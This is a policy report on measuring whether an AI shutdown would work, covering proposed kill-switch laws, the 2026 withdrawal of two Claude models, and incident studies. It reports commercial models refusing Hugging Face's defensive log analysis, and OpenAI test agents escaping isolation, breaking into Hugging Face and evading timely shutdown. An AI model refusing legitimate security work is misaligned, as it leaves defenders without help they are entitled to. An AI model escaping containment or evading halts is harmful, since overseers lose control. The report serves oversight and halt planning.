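# How to measure whether a society-wide AI shutdown would work

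## What an AI shutdown capacity is and what would count as proof that it works

An AI shutdown capacity is the ability to stop an AI model already in use, at short notice, when it has become dangerous or looks likely to. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch". Refineries and chemical plants already have similar safety systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

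A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. A halt stops inference, which means running the model to produce text, code or actions. Training, the process that makes the model, is separate, and a government might halt one without the other. The instruction to stop, called a halt order, is an authenticated message that names a model or a class of models. Halting a model doesn't mean deleting it, since investigators will want to know what went wrong and the owner will want to bring the model back.

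AI shutdown moved from theory into legislation in the summer of 2026. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Bills to let the US government order a halt reached Congress that July, and California began work on its own version in September.

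The same OpenAI paper distinguishes the parties who handle a model after its release, and its list is a good guide to who would have to act in a halt. The developer builds the model and can close its own app and programming interface. Inference providers, often cloud companies, run models on their machines, and each would have to stop the copies it runs. Deployers build the model into products for other people. Some customers run a model on servers they own, where the developer may have no control over it. A government can order any of these parties to stop, but it usually operates none of the machines, so the order works only if the people who operate them comply.

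Most of this stays simple when one company withdraws one product. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes such a case, in which two of Anthropic's models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Customers who lose one model can buy a rival's, but a society-wide halt could remove the rival's model too, along with any backup system that runs on it. Every hospital, bank and call centre that depends on the halted models would look for help at the same time. Many separate organisations would also have to obey the order, and some would be slow to respond or beyond the government's reach. Nobody has tried a halt of that size, which is why it is hard to decide what would count as evidence that one would work.

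### Authority, ability and demonstrated performance

People who argue about kill switches often talk past each other because the phrase covers three separate things.

Legal authority is the power to order a halt. A statute or contract creates it, and a lawyer can check for it by reading the text. Technical ability is the means of carrying out the order, such as software that cuts off access, an engineer with the right credentials, or a provider who can find every copy of the model. An inspector can check for it by examining the system. Demonstrated performance is a record of what happened when someone used those means under stated conditions. It can be established only by measuring results, such as how many minutes passed and how much of the model's use stopped.

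Any of these can exist without the others. A president could sign a law authorising a shutdown order that no company can carry out. A company can have a working off switch that no official has the power to make it use. Both the authority and the ability can also be in place for years without anyone noticing that the engineer who held the credentials has left.

Most of the public argument concerns authority and ability. Congressman Ted Lieu, who wrote the best-known of the federal bills, called it imperative that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, as quoted in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) on his office's website. Having a switch and the authority to use it doesn't establish that using it would work. TechTarget, a technology news site, reports that some companies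 already write terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors. Such a term gives the customer a right, and perhaps a refund if the vendor fails to honour it, but it also doesn't establish that a shutdown would work.

Some sources do ask for a shutdown capacity to be shown to work. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk officers, advises firms to write down how each important AI system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what breaks downstream, and then to rehearse, first in a tabletop exercise and later live. This is general advice from a trade site with no test results behind it, but it is close to the right list.

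### The five measures

Five measurements together describe how well a halt works. An invented example shows how they differ, and every number in it is made up.

Suppose a developer sells a model called Harrow, which answers 100 million requests an hour. Of these, 60 million arrive through the developer's own app and programming interface, 25 million arrive through two cloud resellers, and 15 million are handled on servers that customers own. The developer and the resellers have working controls that can stop Harrow, but nobody has such a control for the customers' servers. At noon one day, a government orders a halt.

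**Coverage** is the share of the target's use that runs where a working halt control exists. For Harrow it is 85%. Coverage measures only reach, so a company with 85% coverage could still take a month to use its halt controls.

**Time to halt** runs from a stated starting point, either the first warning or the order itself, until a stated share of the targeted inference has stopped. Harrow's developer shuts its own service at 12:10, and the resellers stop at 15:00, after spending the early afternoon checking that the order is genuine. Measured from 12:00, the time to halt is ten minutes for half of Harrow's use and three hours for 80% of it. There is no figure for 90%, because the halt never reaches that share. The starting point and the share both need stating, because a press officer would probably report only the ten minutes.

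**Share stopped** is the fraction of targeted inference that has ceased at a given moment, compared with its level before the order. It can differ from coverage. Suppose that by 16:00 some users have moved to the customers' servers, raising traffic there from 15 million requests an hour to 20 million. The share stopped is then 80%, although coverage was 85%. It could also be higher than coverage, if customers switched off their own servers when asked. The share stopped doesn't measure how much inference ran before that moment. If traffic on each channel is steady until the channel closes, 130 million requests go through in the first three hours after the order: 10 million at the developer, 75 million at the resellers and 45 million on the customers' servers. This total is the residual inference, and it may matter more than any percentage if the danger is an agent breaking into computers.

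**Continuity of critical services** is the extent to which hospitals, power grids and the like keep working while the model is off. Each service has an outage tolerance, the longest interruption before serious harm follows, and a fallback, which may be a manual procedure, older software or a different model. Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre uses Harrow, through a reseller, to sort emergency calls. It can cope for 20 minutes without help, but its fallback, extra staff with paper cards, takes 45 minutes to assemble. Unless somebody warns the centre beforehand, the halt leaves a gap of 25 minutes in which people may die. Measurements of the halt itself would not reveal this gap. If the reseller cut off access faster, the time to halt would improve, but the dispatchers would have less warning.

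**Time to safe restart** is the time from the halt until the model returns to service, including the time engineers need to find the cause and check the remedy. Harrow's engineers could turn the model back on within an hour, but finding the fault takes them six days and checking the repair takes three more, so their time to safe restart is nine days. A very short restart time may mean that nobody looked for the cause.

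Averaging these measures into one score would hide where a shutdown fails. Stopping Harrow's main service quickly does nothing about the copies on customers' servers, and no amount of coverage helps the dispatch centre. What counts as good enough on each measure is partly a political choice, which has to be made after the measurements.

### What the proposed laws would require anyone to show

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes closest to addressing the subject directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). It would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.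 The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring each of those companies to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also gives the Secretary an emergency power to order the company to act after determining that a serious incident has occurred. The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government must then verify compliance through an audit, system data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

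That last step is a strength because the government doesn't have to take the company's word. But the audit follows an actual emergency, so the first official measurement of the switch would be of how it performed when it was needed. The bill doesn't set a time limit for stopping, specify what percentage of use must stop, or require a drill. Also, if a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the law doesn't treat it as a violation. On a plain reading, that could excuse a company whose switch failed in the emergency and worked three weeks later.

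The public might not learn much either way. The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. After an order, the Secretary must report to Congress on the reasons for it, the actions ordered and the company involved. The report doesn't have to include how quickly or completely the model stopped.

The Secretary could improve some of this after enactment by adding time limits or exercises in the yearly rule updates. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model. A company can appeal a shutdown order, but the bill has no procedure for deciding when the danger has passed and systems can restart. The German broadcaster DW notes that even a successful bill would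 rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an order, are meant to secure that cooperation, but they may not be enough for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) is a much broader bill on the oversight of advanced AI. Its emergency section, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, its deployment or a developer's internal use of it. The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could act before an incident. The Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident, though the incident need not have hurt anyone. A model that hides its actions from a monitoring system would qualify. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals.

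The two bills have nearly opposite gaps in the evidence they require. Each FRONTIER order must contain a timeline for compliance, the corrective action that would remove the risk and the criteria for lifting the order. But the July text doesn't explicitly require developers to maintain the means of stopping, and it has no step for verifying that they stopped. A single law with the Kill Switch Act's audit and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and exit criteria would be better than either, though it would still lack a rehearsal.

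In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By 23 November, an updated version of the bill included penalties for near misses and wider incident reporting. Three House members had also published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither bill was law on that date, according to Bureau of AI.

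California came closer than Congress to asking for a shutdown capacity that works, at least at first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order doesn't create a kill switch, although headlines called it a kill switch order. It told a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, several possible changes to the law. One was a required kill switch for the most advanced models, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation. This is the best wording in any American proposal described here. It would require proof that the switch works, and one successful test in the year of purchase wouldn't be enough.

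Recommendations released on 18 November would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" to shut down their models if needed, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to a summary from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). "Verified" describes the protocols, which are documents. An auditor could verify one by reading it and finding it sensible, or by making the company carry it out and timing the shutdown. These are very different standards of proof, and legislators will have to choose between them when they write the statute.

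It will also need verifiers. The September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which independent verification organisations can apply for approval. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

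### The case for preparing a halt, and the trouble with the word "switch"

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that governments may want to establish the capability for a coordinated halt before an emergency, and they set out the technical measures it would need. One can accept this without being as alarmed as they are. A government that prepares and never needs a halt loses the money it spent, but one that needs a halt and hasn't prepared will spend the crucial hours finding out which companies run the model, whom to call and whether the person who answers believes the order is real. Even with working controls, Harrow's resellers took three hours over that last point alone.

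Preparation is also the only way to get evidence without causing too much disruption. Dispatch centres can rehearse with paper cards when demand is low, and a reseller can practise authenticating an order without stopping anything. If nobody does these things beforehand, the procedures will be tested for the first time in an emergency.

A mechanism that can stop a widely used model can also stop it by mistake, or at the command of someone who has stolen the credentials or has a political motive. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a fair criticism of the drafts, mostly about authority, and it supports narrow powers and careful authentication. It is a weaker argument against testing whether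 the controls work, because an official who knows that a halt would leave an ambulance service without cover for 25 minutes has a better reason to hesitate than one who is guessing.

CSET raises a more basic doubt about whether there is a switch at all. Feldgoise and colleagues describe many possible levels of intervention, from the chips and the data centre up through the network to the software that lets a model act. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the model's developer. Each also offers narrow and blunt options, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one internet address or cutting the links between many. Blunter actions do more collateral damage. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking his address or his access may be enough, but stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator noticing may take several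 broad interventions by organisations that have never worked together.

The claim that "the kill switch works" can't be tested until someone specifies the model, the kind of incident, the controls and who operates them. Harrow's developer, for example, might block a single abusive account in under a minute in all of a hundred trials. That would be good evidence that the developer can block abusive accounts, but no evidence that it can stop a copy of Harrow running on a machine it doesn't know about.

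## What actual stops of AI systems have shown

Nobody has halted AI across a whole society, but companies, courts and regulators have stopped individual AI systems many times. For two stops in the summer of 2026, enough dates and clock times are public to try out the five measures. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew two new models after an order from the US government. In July, Hugging Face removed a group of AI agents from its systems without knowing whose they were. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys older cases, covering 1,213 incidents of AI harm and what, if anything, stopped each one.

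### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary to say that the models' safeguards could be bypassed, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model, but failed. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. A written directive arrived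 at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's status page announced at 8:50 p.m. that the company had suspended access, according to *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (IsDown, 2026), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks outages. But Fable 5 still worked for some people after that. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was running a script that sent it "hi" about once a minute. He got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59 with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

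His log is the best public evidence of when the model stopped. The time it took to halt depends heavily on which event one counts from.

| Starting point | Eastern time | Time until Willison's first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning to the government | Thursday | About a day |
| Phone call with the 90-minute demand | Friday, 1:00 p.m. | 8 hours 59 minutes |
| Written directive | Friday, 5:21 p.m. | 4 hours 38 minutes |
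| Anthropic's notice that it had suspended access | Friday, 8:50 p.m. | 1 hour 9 minutes |

The fairest measure of how fast Anthropic carried out the order is 4 hours 38 minutes, since the directive was the first formal instruction it received. That figure includes both the time lawyers spent reading the letter and the time engineers spent changing a setting, and nobody has published the split. The earlier hours went mostly on an argument, which took longer than the shutdown. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Axios that it never refused to resolve the issue.

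The last row of the table shows that press releases can be an unreliable way to measure a halt. Anthropic announced the suspension more than an hour before at least one customer lost access. There may be an innocent reason, such as a gradual shutdown that started at 8:50, but an observer who used the announcement as the stop time would have been wrong about that customer.

One customer's log can also make a stop look more complete than it was. In the invented Harrow example, a customer running the same script on the developer's own interface would have recorded a stop after ten minutes, while 40% of Harrow's use continued elsewhere.

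Outside Anthropic, Fable 5 is available chiefly through cloud companies that resell it, and no stop time for any of them is public. Amazon Web Services (AWS) told its customers at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), but AWS could have cut access before or after sending that notice. GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but gave no hour. There is nothing comparable for Google's or Microsoft's cloud. So it isn't possible to say whether the resellers cut access as quickly as Anthropic did or hours later, and planners would need to know that before relying on them in a larger shutdown.

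### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. It didn't order Anthropic to switch the models off. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but it doesn't show their nationality. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no other way to comply.

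The government had the authority to order a narrow halt, but the company had the technical ability to carry out only a broad one. None of the five measures penalises stopping more use than the order covered. Stopping the American users as well did not lower the share of targeted use that stopped, and it made the order much easier to carry out. Anyone who scores a halt should therefore also count the use that nobody meant to stop.

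The halt was also narrow in that it left every other Claude model running, which gave customers a fallback. Anthropic later tested the technique from Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the ability that had alarmed the government was still available from several other models after it stopped the two it named.

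### How the withdrawal scores on the other measures

Coverage was probably close to 100%, although nobody has published a figure. Anthropic listed the channels for Fable 5's return as its own products and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic or a business partner could close each one. Nothing suggests that any customer held a copy of the weights. Fable 5 was easy to halt because it had no equivalent of Harrow's 15% on customers' own servers.

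The share stopped was probably also close to 100% by the end of the night, but this is again a judgement from scattered notices. On 15 June, AWS was still telling customers that both models were unavailable to all users in all regions, according to a notice copied by Pingoru (2026), another outage tracker. Nobody outside the companies can compute the share stopped or the residual inference without counts of requests before and after the order. The residual inference could be large, because Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some of them were using it for four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

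There is very little evidence on how stops affect critical services. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5, but Carns didn't say what for, and no public account describes harm to a patient or a service. The model had been on sale for only three days, so hospital staff would still have remembered how to work without it.

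Anthropic's status history lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the recommended fallback, apparently at 10:03 p.m. that Friday, four minutes after Willison's cut-off (copy at IsDown, 2026). A rush of displaced users could have caused them. But the entry gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble several times in the following days, so the timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic's traffic logs would show whether displaced users caused the errors.

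The time to restart is the best documented of the five. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to restore access through cloud resellers as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working on Amazon's service the same day.

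That makes about 14 days for some Mythos users and 19 for the public. Sources differ even on this simple number. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded it down to two weeks, Rasser gave it as 18 days, and Classmethod called it about three weeks. It is harder to separate repair from negotiation, since the 19 days include both. If the engineers had their classifier ready after a week, the rest of the time went to negotiation.

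### The OpenAI agents that Hugging Face stopped

In the Fable case, everybody knew which model to stop and whom to call, but neither was known when the intrusion into Hugging Face began the following month.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face staff detected it, removed the intruder from their systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack and that it didn't know which model was behind it, or whether that model was a commercial one or one that anyone can download (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

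The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security team to strange activity inside its research systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. According to the dates in OpenAI's technical report, this was four days after the public disclosure and seven days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

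Hugging Face defended itself well, but its defence wasn't a halt in the sense used here, because a halt stops inference and the inference was happening at OpenAI. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems, while OpenAI's test runs continued. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents in those tests were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The share of targeted inference that Hugging Face stopped may have been close to zero.

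A government with every power in the proposed laws also could not have ordered a halt between 13 and 20 July, because a halt order has to name a model and nobody could name one. The time to halt a rogue agent therefore includes the time to find out whose it is. That took a week here, even though the owner was a large company with a security team and a reason to look. It could have taken longer if a criminal had been running a downloaded model and trying to hide.

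Once OpenAI knew, it quickly stopped the active runs of the test, but stopping the model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away the weights. The same report gives 25 July as the date on which OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On 29 July the company shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. Stopping the models therefore took three, five or nine days after the agents were traced, depending on which date counts as the end. The last version carried so little traffic that it would barely affect the share stopped. Still, it was running six days after the reported shutdown, even though conditions were about as favourable as they get, with an unreleased model running inside its developer's own research systems.

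OpenAI also had two earlier chances. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking tests, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found a more serious compromise and took the affected internal service offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The events that ended at Hugging Face began the next day. The restart was fast but unsafe. The engineers had repaired real faults, but the leaders responsible for the response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents communicating with one another.

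Hugging Face used language models to detect the attack and then to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models, which Forlini names as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the analysis because the logs looked like hacking. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. A society-wide halt could take AI tools away from defenders while they are still fighting the threat that prompted it. Models on private servers, like the one Hugging Face fell back on, would also be the hardest to shut down.

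### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Two cases from one summer may be unusual. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied a larger set from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. His copy dates from May 2026, before both of the cases above, and held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and dropped 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

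Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident independently. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system. They also judged whether a stop would have been feasible and, where the means were lacking, whether the gap was in law or in technology. Perez fixed the questions before the classification began, settled disagreements by written rules and decided the hard cases himself.

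Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. His definition of a stop excludes withdrawing a product after the harm is complete, so a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot counts as a case with no stop, whatever regulators did later. The other 241 incidents break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
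| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The built-in cut-off comes last, and it is the only one of these that resembles a switch. In the collection's typical stops, people in institutions decided to stop something and then found a way to do it. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

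Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but the means didn't exist. He attributes 506 of those to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. He classed no incident as impossible to stop.

A shutdown law is meant for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Among these, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5, so legislation would probably solve less of the problem than the overall figures suggest. Most of those 30 cases involve vehicles and robots, and just six involve software agents. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are closer to an escaped AI agent than several hundred deepfakes are.

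### How far to trust the coding and the database

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. These rates somewhat overstate their agreement, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was feasible. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but 0.32 is still low for the judgement that the argument about missing authority depends on.

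Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding in 5. There is no agreement figure for the choice between missing law and missing technology. That result also depends on his decision to count harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that no software can reliably screen out deepfakes would reclassify many of the 506 as missing technology.

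A bigger problem here is that the database covers only things that went wrong and were reported. If an engineer stops a misbehaving system before anyone notices, there may be no incident to record. The database probably undercounts built-in cut-offs most, since the good ones act before there is anything to report, so the 13% doesn't measure the value of technical switches. The 80% mostly counts cases in which nobody tried to stop the system, so it is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI.

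The study establishes that institutions have stopped AI systems by several different routes, and that the built-in switch is a minor one in the public record. It gives no durations or shares of use stopped. A regulator could not compute any of the five measures from its results and would have to go back to the incidents one at a time.

### From one withdrawn product to many systems

The Fable withdrawal in June 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of a government-ordered halt. The developer disagreed with the order but carried it out worldwide the same evening, and at least two other companies announced on the same date that they were cutting off access too. Until then, a sceptic could have doubted that a developer would comply so quickly with an order it opposed.

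But it was only one company, and it cooperated. If the aim is to stop nearly everything, a halt across several companies takes as long as the slowest one. Suppose that ten developers each have a 90% chance of stopping within five hours of an order (an invented figure, and a generous one given a single example). If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten stop in time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In practice they would share some causes of delay, such as a government office swamped with calls from lawyers. All ten would then stop in time more often than 35% of the time, but failures would tend to involve several developers at once.

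It also took most of a day to get cooperation from a company that says governments should be able to block unsafe models. Other developers may not share that view, and some are in countries where a letter from the US Commerce Department has no authority. The developer of GLM-5.2 couldn't have recalled the copy on Hugging Face's servers.

For hospitals and power grids, the most important difference between the Fable 5 shutdown and a society-wide one is the fallback. When Fable 5 went offline, the error message named a replacement that was still running. In a society-wide shutdown, the replacement would be offline too. Fable 5 was also new, whereas many of the customers affected by a society-wide shutdown would have relied on their models for years and may have let their old procedures lapse. The quiet weekend after 12 June is therefore weak evidence of what would happen then.

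The public record of this episode consists of press notices, but Anthropic and its cloud partners presumably have logs of how many requests for Fable 5 each channel served, minute by minute, on the night of 12 June, and how much traffic moved to Opus 4.8. Publishing those counts would reveal no secrets about the model and would provide the first proper measurement of an AI halt.

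## Listing everything the halt must reach

Request counts for Fable 5 would be informative because Anthropic knew every channel through which it sold the model. Most halts would begin with a less complete list of deployment surfaces, the places where a model runs and the channels through which people reach it. If a surface is missing from the list, nobody sends it the order to halt, and nobody notices that it is still running because its traffic isn't in the totals. An incomplete list therefore makes a halt look faster and more complete than it was.

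### Which models the order covers

A product name is a poor way to identify a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, could have kept running if the June directive had named only Fable 5.

The weights are a better identifier. Engineers can check whether two servers hold the same file by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and customers often change weights by fine-tuning a model. This means training it a little further on their own examples, for example so that it drafts contracts in the firm's house style. The fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original's abilities but has a new hash and often a new name. An order meant to reach such copies has to name the original model and everything derived from it, and somebody has to keep a record of those derivatives.

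California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under their control, according to Perez. The phrase "under their control" leaves out a copy that a customer has fine-tuned and runs on its own machines. The AI Kill Switch Act defines the systems it covers by what their computing power cost, but doesn't specify whether later versions or fine-tuned copies count. A copy of a $100 million model probably counts as a $100 million model, but a company's lawyers could argue that the copy cost a few thousand dollars to make. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this in the yearly rules.

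In *Beyond Training*, an assessment of twenty ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) describes a related problem with thresholds based on training. Developers can get the abilities of a leading model while staying under such a threshold in several ways, including giving a cheaper model more computing time for each answer. Ansari also finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the hosting platform can survive. An inventory that marks a fine-tuned copy as stoppable should therefore record which kind of control would stop it.

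Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is billed for it. Developers run their own models to write code, do research and test new versions, sometimes long before any customer sees them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from this kind of work. The Kill Switch Act would require a covered company to be able to stop inference of its covered models, which seems to include internal use. But the emergency power applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so a company in its position could argue that the government had no power to order a halt. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, though, and this environment had plainly failed. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act applies to internally used systems, with narrow exceptions, but that the practical side of those duties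 remains undeveloped.

These choices go into the order in advance. Suppose the target for Harrow, the invented model from earlier, is the current weights, two older versions, every fine-tuned copy and all internal use.

### Six sites where somebody can stop an agent

An AI agent is a model joined to an ordinary program. The model can only write a request to send an email, and the program, which holds the account password, sends the email. The two usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene.

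| Site | Who usually controls it | What carries on if only this site stops |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model still answers everyone else, and someone can restart the program elsewhere |
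| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold keep working, since export controls govern buying and not use |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the building remain, and the logs may be lost |

Suppose a wholesaler has a purchasing agent that runs on Harrow. If the wholesaler shuts down the agent's program, the purchasing stops, but Harrow keeps running for every other customer. If Harrow's developer stops the model instead, the agent can't plan any more purchases, but an order for 400 pallets that it placed a second earlier still goes through. Closing the tool interfaces or the program's server doesn't stop the model's inference either. A surface counts toward coverage only if somebody can stop the model's output, its servers, its chips or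 their power. Controls over the tools and the program still belong in the plan because they limit what the agent's unfinished work can do, though no intervention at any of the six sites can recall a message or reverse a payment.

Stopping the wholesaler's agent completely would involve at least four organisations, and a chip maker might be a fifth. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control at each level the "intervention owner", and advise officials to work out who that is, how to contact them and how to verify the result. An inventory should therefore list both a company name and a duty desk for every surface.

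The law can be a bad guide to who that owner is. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's legal provider in place of the company that trained the model and still operates it. Perez points out that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. None provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once, and no instrument in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply. Perez acknowledges that his list of sites isn't exhaustive. The agents in the OpenAI incident communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have been a seventh way to interrupt them, but it seems unlikely that anyone would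 have listed it beforehand.

### Coverage, weighted by use

The list is long even for a single AI company. Software developers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through the company's own programming interface, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to the research firm Sacra, and can build them into their own products. Anthropic's coding tool also runs in terminals, text editors and cloud sessions. It makes sense to list these by where the inference happens rather than by what the customer sees, because a terminal tool and a phone app that call the same servers will stop together, while an app that draws on two clouds has to be stopped in both.

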